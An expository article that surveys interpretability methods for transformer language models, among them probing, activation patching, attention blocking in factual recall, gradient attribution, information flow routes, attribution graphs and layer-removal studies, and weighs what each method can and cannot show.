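*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could read three properties, including the nesting depth and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions that encoded depth hardly affected performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because one removes directions from a vector and the other cuts a connection. Information about depth might have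 remained in a form that the removal missed.

Larger models show similar gaps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on a probe trained on final-layer states from trials that a model got wrong. The probe found the right answer in 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the answer as present but not used, but the model may have used the information and still scored a wrong answer slightly higher.

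In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe for syntax scored 1.000 on a 14-billion-parameter model, while the model's answers scored 0.792. The model's errors were concentrated in sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where Mary is the one who leaves. Reading the hidden state through the model's output matrix also gave 0.792. The hidden state therefore contained the syntactic distinction, but partly along directions that the output matrix doesn't turn into the right answer.

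### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the output by copying it from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on "prison cell" (the clean text) and save every hidden state.
2. Run it on "blood cell" (the corrupted text) and record the output.
3. Run "blood cell" again, but replace the hidden state of one token at one layer with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.
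4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines the effect as M(patched) − M(corrupted), where M is a number such as the probability of "door". Dividing by the gap between the two original runs puts it on a common scale:

effect = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

If "door" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 49% after the patch, the patch restores 44 of the 55 percentage points lost, an effect of 0.8. Each combination of layer and token needs its own run, so a full map of an 80-layer model on a 1,000-token text takes 80,000 runs.

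Patching different tokens can show that information has moved. At the embedding, the two texts differ only in the first token, so patching that token restores the clean output completely and patching "cell" does nothing. After the last layer the reverse is true, because the model predicts the next word from the state at "cell" alone. Researchers therefore know before running the experiment that the information moves somewhere in between. The experiment can show them where it moves and whether it passes through other tokens on the way.

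*For What Reason?* (2026) used sentences in which "so" or "yet" determines whether "able" or "unable" should follow. In a LLaMA model, patching early to middle layers at "so" or "yet" changed the prediction. Patching the final token had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer from around layer 15 onward. Patching the attention outputs had clear effects, while patching the feed-forward outputs had almost none. This is what one would expect if the patches were tracking information that passes between tokens.

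Scott and colleagues patched the homonym pairs whose vectors move closer together in late layers, swapping hidden states between the two contexts. Swapping late-layer states strongly affected the predictions in all three of their models, though this was inevitable at the last layer. Their result for Llama-3.2-3B is more informative because swapping middle-layer states already had a substantial effect.

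A patch replaces everything that differs between the two states, so it can't separate word sense from topic or position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that the copied state may not fit the rest of the corrupted text, and that patching one route may have a misleadingly small effect if the model has another route to the same answer. It recommends also removing the state, patching unrelated states as a control, and repeating the test on new prompts.

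### Blocking attention: how GPT-2 recalls a fact

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so blocking it tests movement directly. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how decoders complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 model and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

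"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested at which layers the last token takes in information from earlier tokens. The experiment blocked attention from the last token to the subject ("Beats Music") in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 or five of GPT-J, then moved this window through the network. Each blocked connection had its attention score set to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. In the middle and upper layers, blocking the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the words for the relation ("is owned by") reduced it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

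They then examined what the subject's vector contains by the time the prompt's last token draws on it. They applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 words occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's embeddings. For "Iron Man", the words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

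Most of these associations came from the model's weights. Setting the outputs of early feed-forward sublayers at that token to zero, for ten layers in a row, reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. So the subject's vector changed greatly and gained a lot of information, but most of that information had not moved there from other tokens.

Finally, they applied the logit lens to what attention adds at the last token, to find the step that delivers the answer. In 68.2% of the sentences, the answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention wasn't just copying the subject's most prominent word. When they blocked attention to the subject, the share of sentences with the answer on top in an attention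 output fell from 68.2% to 30.2%.

Some of the remaining 30.2% may be leakage, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Tokens such as "is" and "owned" can draw on "Beats Music" in lower layers and pass the information on. Blocking also raises the weights on all the other tokens, as it did in Voita and colleagues' test of influence. The subject in this sentence also includes the first token of the text, which has a nearly constant hidden state that later layers may use regardless of the subject, so part of the 60% drop could come from losing access to that state.

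The account also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, at the last subject token, attention in the early layers contributes more than the feed-forward parts do.

### How much of a hidden state comes from its own token?

Attention weights don't reliably measure what each token contributes. If two tokens have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different weights can generally give the same output once a text is long enough (more than 65 tokens for BERT).

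They also tested whether a hidden state still identifies its own input token. They trained a linear map from BERT's hidden states back to the input embeddings, then looked for the embedding in the same text that was closest to the map's output. At the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The test is fairly easy, because the texts averaged only 58 tokens and the embeddings included position. Rizwan and colleagues, whose probes had to choose from the whole vocabulary, saw accuracy fall much more clearly with depth in newer decoders.

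To measure how much each input token contributes to a hidden state h, Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which measure how strongly h responds to a tiny change in the input embedding xᵢ:

share of token i = |∂h/∂xᵢ| / Σₖ |∂h/∂xₖ|

A token's median share of its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share in 30% of cases. In a 58-token text, 10.7% is about seven times the average share of the other tokens. This small share is compatible with the 93% recovery rate for token identity, because a token may need only a small, distinctive part of the vector to remain identifiable.

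However, gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. Suppose one coordinate at "cell" is stuck at its maximum of 1 after "prison" and at its minimum of −1 after "blood". A tiny change to "prison" doesn't affect the coordinate, so the gradient is zero, even though replacing "prison" with "blood" would change the coordinate from 1 to −1.

### Information flow routes

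*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces a prediction backwards through the network without changing anything. The method starts at the hidden state that produces the prediction, splits it into the vectors that sum to it, keeps the important ones and repeats the process at the states they came from. Attention can be split by source token because its output is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the output at "cell" is 0.7 times a vector computed from "prison" plus 0.3 times one computed from "cell".

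If the vectors add up to y, the importance of one of them, z, depends on how close it is to y:

- proximity(z) = max(|y| − |z − y|, 0)
- importance(z) = proximity(z) / the sum of all the proximities

Here the length |y| is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose (3, 0) from the residual stream and (1, 1) from "prison" add up to (4, 1), which has length 5. Their distances from the sum are 2 and 3, so their proximities are 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 − 3 = 2, and their importances are 60% and 40%.

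This formula misses some important contributions. When attention adds (0, 0.1) to (10, 0), the addition has an importance of just under 1%. Ferrando and Voita discarded contributions below a threshold, which ranged from 1% to 4% depending on the experiment, so they would have dropped the connection that decides between "door" and "count". The formula also ignores erasure. If a head adds (−2, 0) to (5, 0), it removes 40% of the vector but gets an importance of 0. This matters because Csordás and colleagues found that many updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B oppose the existing hidden state.

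Massive activations also distort the result. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that almost no component affects the first full stop of a text in most layers. But the massive activation at that token can make up about three quarters of the vector's length, so updates to the other coordinates would score low even if those coordinates changed a great deal.

The method still recovered most of what earlier researchers had found by patching. When GPT-2 completed "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the routes consisted mostly of attention heads already known from patching, but also included several heads that are active on almost any text. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

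Ferrando and Voita also showed how much patching depends on the comparison text. In sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 has to produce a number above 32. Earlier researchers had used 01 in place of 32 in the comparison text. With 01, the routes included the same heads in both texts, because the model still has to produce a larger number. With 00, those heads became less important in the comparison text and stood out as specific to the task.

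*The Same But Different* (2024) used both methods and found that their results agreed on its main claims. It notes that information flow routes don't need matched pairs of texts but tend to produce larger and more generic sets of components.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic work with smaller units than whole hidden states. They trained a separate network to imitate a model's feed-forward parts using millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as one that responds to mentions of Copenhagen.

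For a given prompt, they freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, and the contribution of feature s to feature t is:

contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t

The graph of these contributions shows which tokens and features fed into the prediction. When an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

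Because attention is frozen, the graph can't explain why a token attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". Information flow routes have the same limitation because they also take the attention weights as given.

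The error terms make the frozen model always reproduce the original output, so a match is not evidence that the graph is right. When the features replaced the feed-forward parts without error terms or freezing, the top prediction matched the original model's in 50% of test cases. These cases were fairly hard, and the original model got them right with less than 80% confidence.

Better evidence comes from changing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects of switching features off. One layer after a change, the real and predicted effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. A path that spans many layers therefore needs more direct testing than one that spans two.

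### Does a small change in direction mean a layer matters less?

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing one layer at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring how much accuracy fell on ten datasets. The tests skipped the first two and last two layers, which are known to matter, leaving 28 layers per model. A layer's relevance score is the share of above-chance accuracy lost when it is removed. If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% and guessing gives 25%, the score is 1 − 15/45 = 0.67.

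One study compared the change in accuracy from removing a layer with one minus the cosine similarity between that layer's input and output, a measure of how far the layer turns the vector. If accuracy always fell in proportion to how far the removed layer turned the vector, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo hardly changes the direction of its input, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average.

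Hinostroza and colleagues attribute such cases to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change. They proved that for any dataset, one can build a perfectly accurate decoder that gets everything wrong once the layer that changes the representation's direction least is removed, however small that change is. The mismatch between the size of a layer's change and its effect on accuracy can therefore be extreme in theory, and milder versions occur in trained models, as the experiments show.

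They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, barely better than the 96.4% expected from a random ranking of 28 layers. The high error rate partly reflects how strict it is to require the exact rank, since layers with nearly equal effects can easily swap ranks.

A layer's relevance also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one. Cosine similarity, however, was much the same for every dataset.

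Removing layers also has a weakness as a test, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and briefly retrained the model, even removing randomly chosen layers gave competitive results. Much of the initial damage may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from missing information. Replacing a layer's output with its average over other texts, as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations, would show whether the later layers need text-specific information from that layer.

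### Which layers pass information to later tokens?

Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B to find out which later computations depend on them. They ran the model on a maths problem, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the later layers, although it changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

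A second version of the experiment tests movement between tokens by skipping a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measuring the effect only on the tokens after it. Attention is the only connection between the earlier and later tokens, so any effect must have passed through it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

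Another experiment replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state, which contains nothing specific to the text. In an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer when done at layers up to about the middle of the network, but had minimal effect at layers after that. Later tokens had apparently already received the information needed from that token by the middle layers.

These results come mostly from ten maths problems, but they show the largest effect over all tokens and problems, which makes the near-absence of effects in the upper half of the layers more convincing. In a model like this, the vector at "cell" could keep changing through the upper layers without passing much more information to the rest of the sentence.

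This may explain a mismatch between two findings about numbers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that Llama and Mistral models space the hidden states of numbers by ratio, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. This pattern was clearest in the later layers. But pushing hidden states along the direction that encodes size affected comparisons between numbers mainly when it was done in early layers. The effect there was 4.1 times that of random directions, compared with 1.2 times in later layers.

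*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports the same mismatch for the boundaries between numbers with different digit counts. Pushing the representation changed the model's confidence by up to 0.621 at layers 5 and 8, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 at layers 16 to 27, where the boundaries were sharpest. The paper concludes that the computation happens while the geometry is still forming. Alternatively, information about the number may already have moved to later tokens by layer 16, so changing the number's own representation after that has little effect.

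### Choosing what to test

Layer-wise measures take little compute, which makes them useful for deciding which layers and tokens to test by intervention. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this for system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's text. They used CKA to compare 17 models' hidden states with and without 20 such prompts. They then ran the models with a prompt but replaced the states at the five most changed layers with states from a run without it, and did the same for the five least changed layers. On ten programming questions, replacing the states at the most changed layers altered the answers more in 16 of the 17 models.

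However, the control is weak because in layers where a prompt hardly changes the states, the replacements are probably almost identical to the originals, so replacing them can't have much effect. Adding random changes of equal size to both groups of layers would give a fairer comparison.

Usama and Chang also conclude that restrictive safety instructions and permissive ones ("you have no restrictions") engage nearly identical pathways, because their CKA profiles across the layers correlate at 0.997. But CKA measures how much a layer's states change, not the direction of the change, so opposite instructions could have opposite effects and still produce the same profile. The programming test didn't check for this. Researchers could check by patching states from a restrictive run into a permissive one and counting how often the model refuses.

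Agreement between a probe and an intervention can also be weaker than it looks. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe for gender-associated features of a prompt's wording was most accurate at layer 5, and patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 7, but the effect at layer 22 was only about 16% smaller. A large effect at layer 0 is also expected if the patch covers the words that differ, because replacing their embeddings amounts to changing the prompt.

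Suppose the silhouette score for the senses of "cell", which measures how well they separate, jumps between layers 4 and 6 of a decoder. One can test whether information moved in those layers by blocking attention from "cell" to "prisoner" in "The prisoner paced the cell" and recalculating the score over many such sentences. If the senses no longer separate, the information arrived in those layers. If they still do, it arrived earlier or through another token, and the feed-forward sublayers may only have magnified it. Blocking attention to an unrelated word in the same layers shows how much disruption any block causes.

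Testing whether the model uses the sense requires a second experiment. The experimenter copies the state at "cell" after layer 6 from a sentence about biology into one about a prison, and measures whether the model's predictions for the following words become more biological. Copying the state from a different prison sentence should change the predictions much less. If the biological state has no effect at layer 6, the model may still use the sense, because later tokens may get it from lower layers. Repeating the experiment at layer 3 can test for this.
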